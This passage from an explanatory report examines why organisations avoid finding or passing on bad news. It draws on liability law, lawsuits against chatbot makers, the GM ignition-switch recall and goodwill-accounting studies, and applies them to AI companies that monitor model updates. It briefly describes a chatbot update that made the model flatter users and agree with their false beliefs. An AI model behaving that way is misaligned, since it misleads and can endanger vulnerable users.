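Under a negligence rule, failing to monitor can itself be a breach. In Arlen and Kraakman's first example, suppose monitoring costs $M$ and only companies that fail to monitor face a penalty, set at twice that cost. A company then expects to pay $2M$ if it doesn't monitor and only $M$ if it does. Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly specified duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

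But AI companies do not yet have a settled standard of reasonable practice to meet. In Axios's article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If few companies monitor for behaviour changes, a company that doesn't can say that it did what others do.

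Ignorance can also be a defence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Such a defence may be honest, but it is much weaker for a company whose records show it saw the danger.

Internal records are even more valuable to plaintiffs when a claim requires actual knowledge. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her, says it sufficiently alleged that Google helped Character.AI and had actual knowledge of the harms. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the judge refused to rule out Google's liability for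 aiding Character.AI. One internal warning could decide such a claim, and a company that never investigates is less likely to have written one.

### When ignorance is no defence

Courts limit this advantage through the doctrine of wilful blindness. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied the French company SEB's deep fryer, using one sold abroad that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check its product for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known about SEB's patent.

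Many companies that neglect monitoring would not meet this legal test. A company that skips routine checks without suspecting a fault lacks the required belief that one is likely. If its staff do suspect a fault but never run the check, a court may still find no deliberate action, because the Supreme Court has held that mere indifference to a known risk is not enough. An order to cancel a check because staff expect a bad result comes much closer to meeting the legal test. The doctrine matters only for claims that depend on knowledge.

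Directors have a separate duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. A court in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, described this duty in *Caremark* (1996). It said that directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up such a system. Later decisions extended liability to directors who have a system but consciously ignore it.

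In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor risks central to the business. The case followed a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream made by Blue Bell, in which three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about food safety, and that managers received warnings that never reached the directors. Blue Bell pointed to its regulatory inspections and ordinary management reports, but the court let the case proceed.

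By the same reasoning, the directors of a company that sells little except an AI model should have some way of learning that the model has become dangerous. But courts ask whether directors tried to set up such a system and seldom ask how well it works, so a mediocre one is usually enough. A gradual fall in the quality of answers may not be serious enough to matter legally. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company, so the people its product harmed get nothing from them.

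Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, would go further and define what a company knows by what its information systems could reliably find. A board that could have discovered a fact with a search lasting milliseconds would have a weaker excuse than one that needed archivists to work for months. The proposed score for a fact is

$$S = \max_{\pi} \; \frac{1 - \varepsilon_\pi}{1 + T_\pi/\tau}$$

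Here $\pi$ is a way of finding the fact, $T_\pi$ is how long it takes, $\tau$ is a reference time and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is its error rate. The company counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal context. Suppose a search of customer complaints would take one hour, the reference time is ten hours and the search is wrong 10% of the time. The score is $0.9/1.1$, or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, the company counts as knowing what the search would have found, even if nobody ran it. If the search took 30 hours, the score would be 0.225 and the company would not count as knowing.

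This removes the benefit of refusing to run an easy search, but it could give companies a reason to keep their records hard to search. Better systems can only raise the score, so a company that invests in them becomes responsible for knowing more. Perrier treats a failure to check a system's reliability as a fault in itself, which would partly solve this problem. The measure also works best for evidence the company already holds. If nobody has tested a model after an update, a search of the records may find nothing.

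### Internal research in court

Lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Instagram, show why a company might worry about its own research. The allegations concern studies of users, not an AI system that changed. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers, which critics and plaintiffs used against the company. In September 2025, current and former employees alleged that Meta had responded by restricting research on sensitive subjects and involving lawyers more closely. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its virtual-reality products.

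Meta called the claims nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It denied any blanket ban on research with young people, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. That figure is evidence against a general refusal to do such research, but Meta could still have blocked the studies most likely to produce damaging results.

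Another allegation appeared in a court filing that became public in November 2025, in a lawsuit by American school districts. The filing described a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta allegedly ended the work instead of publishing it or investigating further. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That is plausible, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. It would help to know whether Meta then tried to answer the same question with a better study.

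Lawyers' advice to a company about its research can become evidence. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications. She found that Meta's lawyers had used them to advise researchers to limit or block findings about harm to teenagers. Meta described these as routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

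AI developers now face similar claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta settled in August.

### Would a duty to warn reduce monitoring?

For AI companies, the argument about knowledge has so far focused on dangerous users. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, notes that OpenAI had earlier flagged her conversations with ChatGPT and suspended her account, but reportedly did not tell the police. Lior also describes a lawsuit over a man's suicide in Florida. The suit claims that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. In both cases, the evidence that the company had been warned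 came from its own monitoring.

Lior considers giving AI companies a duty that many American therapists have. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior warns that a broad version of this duty could lead AI companies to monitor less to avoid learning what would trigger it. She therefore proposes a narrow duty that would arise only after a system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. Companies would not have to act on every false alarm, but they could still avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers, unless the law also required a minimum amount of review.

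The opposing argument is that liability makes companies look harder for problems. Axios describes liability as a direct financial incentive to identify risks, test for them and build protections before release. Several US senators made a similar case for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of liability at different times. Before release, a product has not yet harmed its customers, so a test can prevent harm without helping anyone claim for the past. After release, the same test may prevent further harm but also help customers claim for harm already done. Liability for the harm itself also gives a company a reason to look for problems, while liability for ignoring a warning does not. Lior told Axios that a court need not understand an AI system's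 internal workings to assign liability, because an incident alone, such as an autonomous car running a red light, may be enough to infer fault. When the outcome is enough to show fault, a company gains little by having no internal records. It gains more when the harm is hard to see from outside, as with the job-screening tool in the previous section.

### Are chatbots products?

American law often applies strict liability to defective products, so a chatbot maker's liability can depend on whether the chatbot is a product. In the leading case, *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). A federal trial court in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss in May 2025. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) explains that the app counts as a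 product if the alleged defect is in its design and not in the ideas or expressions it produces. *Product Liability and Safety* (Chambers, 2026) describes this as an extension of reasoning that courts had already applied to social media platforms.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and her ruling does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026. In a separate suit over a man's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A California court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI without deciding whether the claims are sound, according to National Law Review's *California Superior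 Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* raises the larger question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If it does, most of these claims would probably fail, including those for negligence.

Ignorance might therefore work as a defence, but a company cannot count on it. The line drawn in *Garcia* is also hard to apply to behaviour changes. An update that removes a safeguard looks like a change in design. One that makes a chatbot more inclined to agree with its users changes both the design and the words it produces, so the two sides would describe it differently. Even where product liability applies, knowledge can matter, because many states ask whether the maker could have foreseen the danger, or require warnings only about risks that experts knew of or could have discovered.

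Full strict liability would remove the excuse of ignorance, but not the advantage of having no records. In the previous section's model, each harmful change cost the company 9 million if it looked and 6 million if it didn't. Suppose 4 million of the 5-million cost of knowing is compensation for people already harmed, which the company owes only if it knew. Under strict liability, it owes that money whenever someone traces the harm. There is a 30% chance of that if the company does not look, which raises the cost of not looking to 7.2 million. The company would then look if it could repair the fault without making past harm easier to trace, because looking would cost 6.2 million. If finding the fault always reveals the past harm, looking still costs 9 million, so the company would not look.

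## Why does bad news stall inside an organisation?

In a real company, the person who could find a fault, the person who could fix it and the owners who will pay for it are usually different people. Suppose knowing about a harmful update costs the company nothing extra. With the earlier numbers, finding and repairing it costs $4 million and ignoring it costs $6 million on average, so the owners want someone to test for it. But the manager who approved the update would lose a $50,000 bonus if a test exposed the fault. If nobody tests, there is a 30% chance that someone traces the harm to the update, and perhaps a 50% chance that the manager still works there by then. Even if the manager would lose $200,000 if both happened, the expected loss is $30,000, so the manager does better without the test.

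A warning can also stall without anyone being dishonest. If it must pass through five people, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

### Choosing not to look

People avoid information even when nobody will fine or sue them for having it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked students to choose between two ways of sharing money with a stranger. Option A paid the student $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid each of them $5. About 74% chose B. In a second version, the students still knew their own payments but not the stranger's. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Students could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. When the payments were in fact the same as in the first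 version, only about 38% chose B.

Not clicking proves little by itself, because a student who would take the $6 regardless has no use for the information. The fall from 74% to 38% is better evidence, and suggests that about a third of the students would treat the stranger fairly if shown the payments but would not go and look. The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. However, Lind and colleagues used a very similar design and found that 78% of participants looked, with no significant rise in selfish choices.

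The meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. On average, 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. The results are consistent with people wanting an excuse that lets them keep thinking well of themselves.

Sharing a decision can also give people an excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another of Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiments, in which two people chose and the stranger lost out only if both were selfish. This made each of them much more likely to choose the selfish option, since neither could be solely to blame.

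Even without legal risk, then, someone may avoid a test result because acting on it would be expensive and ignoring it would feel wrong. But the experiments cannot show how often this happens in companies. The students dealt with a stranger and a few dollars, and could press a button for a clear answer, whereas an engineer has a boss, a career and professional standards to consider, and the test may be inconclusive. Some of these differences give the engineer more reason to look, since a colleague may find the fault anyway and whoever catches it first may get the credit.

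### Not passing it on

People who learn bad news may keep it from the person who needs it. In a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants took a telephone message for someone who had not yet arrived. The message asked that person to call home about either good or bad news. Participants passed on the good news more readily and more fully. They had not caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by delivering it, so an employee who must report their own mistake to a boss may well be more reluctant.

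Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that whole organisations can fall silent. In their account, managers who dislike criticism and believe they know best keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to object. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Morrison and Milliken did not test this theory, but they cited earlier interviews in which about 70% of 260 American employees said they were afraid to raise problems. In 2003, with Patricia Hewlin, they reported interviews with 40 employees, of whom 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common fear was of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. These are people's own accounts, and nobody checked how many of the unspoken concerns were correct. Senior managers can also withhold bad news from people above them, including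 investors.

### How a warning becomes normal

Bad news can also reach the right people and stop alarming them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging these seals, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and the engineers worked out why the remaining margin was sufficient and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next case of damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It required no secrecy, since the engineers presented their reasoning in formal reviews.

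A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If a fault destroys one flight in 25 on average, there is still about a 38% chance that 24 flights in a row will be unharmed ($0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$).

Critics of such explanations point out that hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, even when asked to ignore the outcome. Vaughan herself stressed that the signals before the *Challenger* launch had seemed mixed, weak or routine to the engineers who received them. To judge an organisation fairly, an investigator would also have to count the similar warnings it accepted that led to no harm, but inquiries into disasters seldom do this.

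### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling more than two million small cars because the ignition could switch off while they were moving. Its board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses for the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). The following year, GM admitted the facts in a detailed statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Most of this chronology comes from that statement.

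In 2001, GM specified the minimum force needed to turn the ignition key out of the "Run" position. The supplier's tests showed that the switch fell below that minimum. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, approved it anyway in 2002, signing one email to the supplier as "tired of the switch from hell". Fortune (2014) reports that Valukas's team found nobody else at GM who knew the switch was below specification.

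A bump from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key in GM's Chevrolet Cobalt, which stalled the engine and cut the power steering and power brakes. Customers complained almost immediately. The Cobalt's quality manager had one stall while he was driving it, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, but he and others considered the problem a matter of convenience because they believed a driver could still steer the car to the side of the road. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the problem received less attention once GM had defined it as a matter of convenience, and that cost then influenced the efforts to fix it.

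In November 2004, GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into changing the cars it was still building. It closed the inquiry four months later because no solution offered "an acceptable business case". It also rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager argued that cost should not decide the matter because losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem, but lost the argument. Meanwhile, GM told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings.

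Turning the key also disabled the airbags, which was its most dangerous effect. Some GM employees had understood this by 2001, but Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 had not. In July 2005, a 16-year-old driver died in Maryland when her Cobalt's airbags failed to open. The car's recorder showed that the ignition was out of the "Run" position. Two teenagers died in a similar crash in Wisconsin in 2006, and a police officer who examined the car identified the link between the ignition and the airbags in a February 2007 report.

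In April 2006, DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators later puzzled over why the airbags failed in older Cobalts and not in newer ones with what looked like the same switch. When one of them asked DeGiorgio in 2012 whether anything relevant had changed, he said no.

By 2011, GM's lawyers had seen enough crash claims to suspect the ignition. They thought the problem was getting too little attention, so they arranged a meeting with the safety investigators. An investigator took the case but had made little progress by March 2012. That spring, engineers examining a Cobalt in a salvage yard noticed how easily the key turned. They sent someone to a fishing shop for a scale to measure the force, and one of them found the old complaints. By the next day, that engineer had reported the switch as the probable cause. Better measurements in May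 confirmed that the switches in most of the older cars were below specification.

GM had to tell the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but took about 20 months. In April 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt confronted DeGiorgio with X-rays of the old and new switches. The switch defect entered GM's formal recall process that November, and GM announced the first recall in February 2014. GM later paid $900 million to settle the criminal case. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries from the defect.

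### Which delays had a motive?

Valukas's internal investigation of GM found no deliberate cover-up, but it found so many committees that nobody could identify who had made a decision, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) records a hearing in which members of Congress discussed two habits from Valukas's report. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that those others were responsible. One employee was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

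The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the report a corporate defence against criminal charges and said it omitted evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Valukas was working for GM, so his conclusion about motive deserves some caution. GM's later admissions are better evidence where they conflict with it.

Divided information explains a great deal about the early years. Engineers who did not know about the airbags weighed the price of a new key against the inconvenience of a stall. NHTSA, which had no commercial interest in selling cars, also missed the connection. Congressional staff concluded that the agency had ample information to identify a potential defect by 2007 but did not explore the link in the police report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review*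 (2014).

However, some of the information was divided on purpose. In 2005, when GM sent dealers a new bulletin about the switch, a senior manager in the safety investigations group ordered staff to leave out the word "stall" to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Dealers who searched for that word could no longer find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers ever received the key insert it recommended. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes another of Valukas's findings, that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Such choices can leave the next investigator genuinely unaware of the problem. DeGiorgio's decision to keep the old part number had the same effect, although his reasons are less clear.

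In the final 20 months, the failure was mainly that people did not pass on what they knew. Some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, but kept the problem outside the formal recall process while they looked for an affordable repair, enough parts and a complete explanation. No employee could report a defect to NHTSA until a committee of three vice presidents had decided that one existed, so delaying the committee delayed the report. One manager argued that GM should not announce a defect before it could repair customers' cars. That is a real concern, but if warned, drivers could at least have taken the extra items off their key rings.

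These 20 months are less than a fifth of the time between the first engineering inquiry and the recall. Punishing people who conceal a known defect would have done little to shorten the rest of the delay.

Some criticism of the engineers can fairly be called hindsight, since even NHTSA agreed at the time that a stall was not necessarily a safety problem. But in March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault that caused a loss of power steering, and acknowledged that this loss alone was a safety defect. Many people at GM had known since at least 2004 that the ignition switch could cause the same loss. By GM's own standard, it should have recalled the cars with that switch too, even if nobody had yet connected the switch with the airbags.

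The company's owners did not benefit from the delay either. The improved key would have cost less than a dollar a car, or a few million dollars at most for all the cars GM later recalled. It would not have prevented every stall, but it was cheap compared with a $900 million penalty. The engineers who rejected it were working to a vehicle budget that did not include the penalty.

### What this predicts for an AI team

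The people who launch an AI system often choose how to measure it afterwards. They know it best, so they can spot faults that an outsider would miss. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they will tend to keep the measures that justified the launch. A team that released a chatbot update because it increased daily use may watch daily use closely and never check whether the chatbot has started agreeing with users' false beliefs.

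How the team classifies complaints matters as much. Suppose users say the chatbot has become too flattering, and the team files this under "tone". The complaint goes to product designers, who weigh it against the update's popularity. Safety staff never see it, so nobody asks how the chatbot now responds to someone with delusions. At GM, classifying engine stalls as a convenience problem allowed engineers to reject a repair because of its cost. A "tone" label could have the same effect, especially when the evidence for a release is a set of good scores and the evidence against it is a vague impression. Some OpenAI testers had such an impression before a GPT-4o update, when they sensed that something was wrong with the model.

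A supplier that replaces a model without changing its name creates the same difficulty GM did when it changed a part but kept the part number, and the supplier's own support team may be as puzzled as the deployer.

An AI company could test whether motive or divided information is the bigger problem. It could give a random sample of old complaints to reviewers who did not know which team had handled them, and count how many they would have sent to safety staff. If motive matters, teams should have missed more safety problems in systems they launched than in similar ones they inherited. If the main problem is that nobody sees all the evidence, teams should have missed about as many in both, and should miss fewer in both once everyone can search the same complaints.

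## How late do company accounts record bad news?

General Motors is a single case, and investigators studied it because it ended badly. Company accounts allow a fairer test. Thousands of listed companies publish them every year, and the share price gives an outside estimate of each company's value. Researchers can pick companies whose share price has fallen, check when the accounts recorded a loss, and count the managers who were right to wait as well as those who were wrong.

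### Holding back known bad news

Managers with bad news may keep quiet in the hope that a later success will hide it. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for evidence of this in share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news until they no longer can, investors will already know most of the good news when the company formally announces it, so the price will rise only a little. A bad announcement will reveal months of trouble at once, so the price will fall further. For example, if each piece of news is worth 1% of the share price and managers save up five bad pieces, the price will fall by 5% in a day, whereas good news will raise it by 1% at a time.

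The study found that prices fell more after bad announcements than they rose after good ones, as predicted, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The announcements included dividend cuts and managers' revisions to their own forecasts, according to the review *The Effect of News*.

Prices could behave this way for other reasons. Finance Professor Blog (2006) suggests that investors may react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011) built a model in which managers with a long-term stake in the company publish very good and very bad news and withhold everything in between. Prices in the model still react more to bad news, even though managers do not hide the worst of it.

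A better test would measure the bad news separately from the announcement. Bao, Kim, Mian and Su tried this in 2019 using short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. They measured the short selling that a company's ordinary characteristics do not explain. Short sellers and managers have much of the same information, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* explains, so unusually heavy short selling suggests that managers know of a problem too. Bao and co-authors concluded that managers generally withhold bad news. Managers withheld less when the company faced a greater risk of lawsuits, and more when they had stronger reasons to support the share price.

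The finding about lawsuits is compatible with Arlen's argument that liability can discourage monitoring, because the two concern different decisions. Fear of being sued for hiding bad news may lead managers to publish what they already know, but it could also stop them from looking for the next problem. Both share-price studies assume that managers already know the bad news, so they can only detect a failure to disclose it.

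### How a company tests its own acquisitions

Goodwill provides evidence about failures to look for bad news and to conclude that there is any. When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the identifiable assets, such as buildings and patents, are worth after subtracting debts. The buyer records the difference as an asset called goodwill. If a company pays $100 million for a business with identifiable net assets of $60 million, it records $40 million of goodwill. Goodwill represents profits the buyer expects from the acquired business, so it should shrink when that business's prospects worsen.

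Until 2001, American companies wrote off part of their goodwill every year, regardless of how the business was doing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, then told them instead to test at least once a year whether their goodwill had lost value. It expected managers to use the test to reveal what they privately knew about future profits.

Managers first estimate the sale price of the part of the company that holds the goodwill. If the estimate is at least as high as that part's value in the accounts, the test ends. Suppose the business bought for $100 million is now worth $85 million, and its other net assets are still worth $60 million. The goodwill is now worth $25 million, and the company must record a loss of $15 million, called an impairment or write-down.

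The estimate usually depends on forecasts. In its simplest form, the value of a business is

$$V = \frac{C}{r - g}$$

where $C$ is the cash it will produce next year, $r$ is the yearly return that investors require and $g$ is the rate at which the cash will grow. With $C$ at $8 million, $r$ at 10% and $g$ at 2%, the business is worth $100 million and passes the test. If $r$ rises to 11%, the value drops to about $89 million and the business fails. If the managers now raise their growth forecast to 3%, the value returns to $100 million. An auditor would struggle to prove that 3% is wrong, and if the growth never comes, the managers can blame the economy.

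Managers also decide which part of the company holds the goodwill. Suppose they combine the acquired business with an older one that is recorded in the accounts at $50 million but is worth $120 million. Together the two are recorded at $150 million but worth $220 million, so the acquired business could lose $70 million in value before the test showed any loss.

### Companies that recorded no loss

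Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, looked for American companies that very probably had a loss to record. Each had goodwill in its accounts, and the company's market value had dropped below its book value and was still below it a year later. Investors therefore valued the whole company, including the goodwill, at less than the net assets recorded in its accounts. They found 124 such cases between 2003 and 2006. In 86 of them (69%), the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

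Ramanna and Watts compared the companies that recorded no write-down with the 38 that did. They looked for signs that managers in the first group had good news that investors did not, and for personal or financial reasons to avoid recording a loss.

| Characteristic | No write-down | Write-down |
|---|---|---|
| Company was buying back its own shares | 24% | 24% |
| Insiders were buying more shares than they sold | 22% | 18% |
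| Annual report used more words about achievement than a similar company's | 57% | 54% |
| Annual report was hard to read | 78% | 59% |
| Loan terms depended on profit or net worth | 78% | 63% |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |
| Stock exchange set minimum accounting requirements | 51% | 53% |

If managers expect better results than investors do, they should buy shares and have little reason to write a report that is hard to read. The companies without write-downs bought shares about as often as the others, and their reports were harder to read. Their shares also did not do clearly better over the following year. Their average return was 22.9%, against 17.2% for companies that recorded a loss, but the medians were 12.4% and 13.3%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

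The evidence about motives is mixed. A write-down reduces profit and net worth, so it can break the terms of a loan or cost the chief executive a bonus. Companies without write-downs were more likely to have such loans and to pay such bonuses, but chance would produce differences this large about 9% and 7% of the time. In eight regressions that controlled for other factors, the loan motive was significant in two and the bonus motive in four. The bonus result is also hard to interpret because bonuses usually depend on profit, so the write-down itself may have cost some chief executives their bonus. Ramanna and Watts found no sign that companies were trying to keep their stock exchange listing. They also found no sign that concern for the share price mattered, perhaps because the price had already fallen.

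Chief executives who had served longer wrote off less, and the relationship was significant in all eight regressions. They are more likely to have made the acquisition in question, so the result resembles the previous section's prediction that AI teams will miss more problems in systems they launched than in ones they inherited. Ramanna and Watts also checked whether new chief executives were simply writing off their predecessors' mistakes in their first year, and found no evidence of it.

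In all eight regressions, companies also wrote off less when the value of their other assets was hard to verify. The opportunity to avoid a write-down therefore predicted missing write-downs more consistently than loans or bonuses did. But the sample is small and the indicators are rough. Accounting rules also allow some losses outside goodwill to go unrecorded, so a company can be worth less than its book value even when its goodwill is sound. Ramanna and Watts required two years of low share prices, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

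### The length of the delay

Kevin Li and Richard Sloan studied the effect of the 2001 rule. In an early version of their paper, summarised in Alpha Architect's *Have Goodwill Accounting Gone Bad?* (2011), they found that companies wrote down goodwill at least two years after their results and share prices had begun to deteriorate, and that investors did not fully anticipate the write-downs. They concluded that the rule had inflated the goodwill in company accounts. In the version published in 2017, they attributed some of the delay to managers exploiting their discretion.

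Cowan, Dilla and Jeffrey cite research by Hayn and Hughes, who found that companies were already taking three to four years to write down the goodwill of a declining business before 2001. The delay mattered less under the old rule, because the routine yearly charge was reducing the goodwill anyway. Like the homeowner's termite treatment described earlier, the charge didn't depend on anyone looking for a problem.

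German companies follow international accounting rules with a similar yearly test. Albersmann and Quick studied 358 listed German companies from 2006 to 2013 in *The Impact of Audit Quality Indicators on the Timeliness of Goodwill Impairments* (2020). If companies recorded losses promptly, write-downs should be more likely in years with poor share returns, but the study found no significant link within the same year. Poor returns one and two years earlier predicted a write-down, which suggests a delay of at least one to two years. They estimated that a return 50 percentage points lower in the previous year raised the odds of a write-down by about 31% ($e^{0.5 \times 0.542} \approx 1.31$). Returns three years back also had some effect, but returns four years back did not.

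The delay varied with the auditor. Companies that used one of the four largest accounting firms recorded losses more promptly, and for them this year's share return did predict this year's write-downs. Companies were slower if they had kept the same auditor for a long time or paid it a lot for other services, either of which might make it less independent. Companies choose their auditors, so the largest firms' clients may be prompter because well-run companies prefer those firms. But Albersmann and Quick also cite a study of 21 countries by Glaum and colleagues, which found that write-downs were delayed where accounting enforcement was weak and more timely where it was strong. If write-downs were late only because losses were hard to estimate, outside supervision should make less difference.

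### The option of a weaker test

Since 2011, American companies have been able to start their goodwill test with a qualitative check, in which managers consider the economy, their industry, costs, results and share price. If they judge that the business is more likely than not worth at least its value in the accounts, they can skip the full valuation. Companies had complained about the cost of valuing goodwill that was obviously sound. The accounting firm KPMG and the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warned that the option could further delay the recording of losses.

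The option closely resembles the weak test in the earlier model, except that the qualitative check cannot produce a write-down, because calculating one requires the full valuation. A manager who stops after the check will therefore record no loss that year.

*Step Zero* (Adame, Lem and Mookerjee, 2025) covers the goodwill disclosures of 2,320 companies from 2011 to 2019, excluding years with a write-down. The share of companies relying on the check alone, without a full valuation, rose from 15% to 34%. These companies tended to be further from a loss and to have stronger share prices and fewer recent write-downs. Most companies used both methods at different times, and 77% went no more than three years in a row without a full valuation.

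The more suspicious cases are companies whose goodwill exceeded the gap between their market value and book value. A full valuation looked necessary in these cases, but 11% of companies relied on the check alone in 2011 and 24% did in 2019. To see whether they were postponing losses, Adame and colleagues counted how many later wrote off at least a tenth of their goodwill.

Where the check looked sufficient, companies that relied on it were less likely to record a large loss over the next two or four years than companies that had done a full valuation. This suggests that managers generally used the check when they had good reason to think the goodwill was sound. Where a full valuation looked necessary, companies that relied on the check were about 6 percentage points less likely to record a large loss within two years. That result is ambiguous, because a company cannot record a loss while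 it keeps skipping the valuation. Within four years, by which time most companies would have done one, those that had relied on the check were no less likely to record a large loss. The two-year difference was also limited to early users, and from 2014 onwards choosing the check no longer predicted fewer losses.

Adame and colleagues found clearer signs of deliberate delay at companies with a motive and little supervision. Some were about to sell new shares, which gave managers a reason to keep profits high, and had either no auditor specialising in their industry or few financial analysts following them. Those that relied on the check were more likely to record a large loss within four years than similar companies that had done the full valuation. When the motive was pressure from short-term investors, the result was weaker and appeared only at companies that few analysts followed.

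Managers relied on the check in 17% of the years when a full valuation looked necessary. Companies with both motive and opportunity to delay losses made up an estimated 6% of these cases. Suspected delay therefore affected about 1% of the years when a valuation looked necessary ($0.06 \times 0.17 \approx 0.01$), but it postponed an estimated $49 billion of losses. The estimate is based on motive and opportunity, as nobody observed the managers' intentions.

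Investors seem to have found the check reassuring. When a company recorded an unexpected loss the following year, its share price fell further if it had relied on the check than if it had done a full valuation. Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2025) found in *Trust, but Verify* that those who finance companies accept late bad news more readily when a company's culture shows integrity. Such trust may often be reasonable, but it also reduces the penalty for reporting bad news late.

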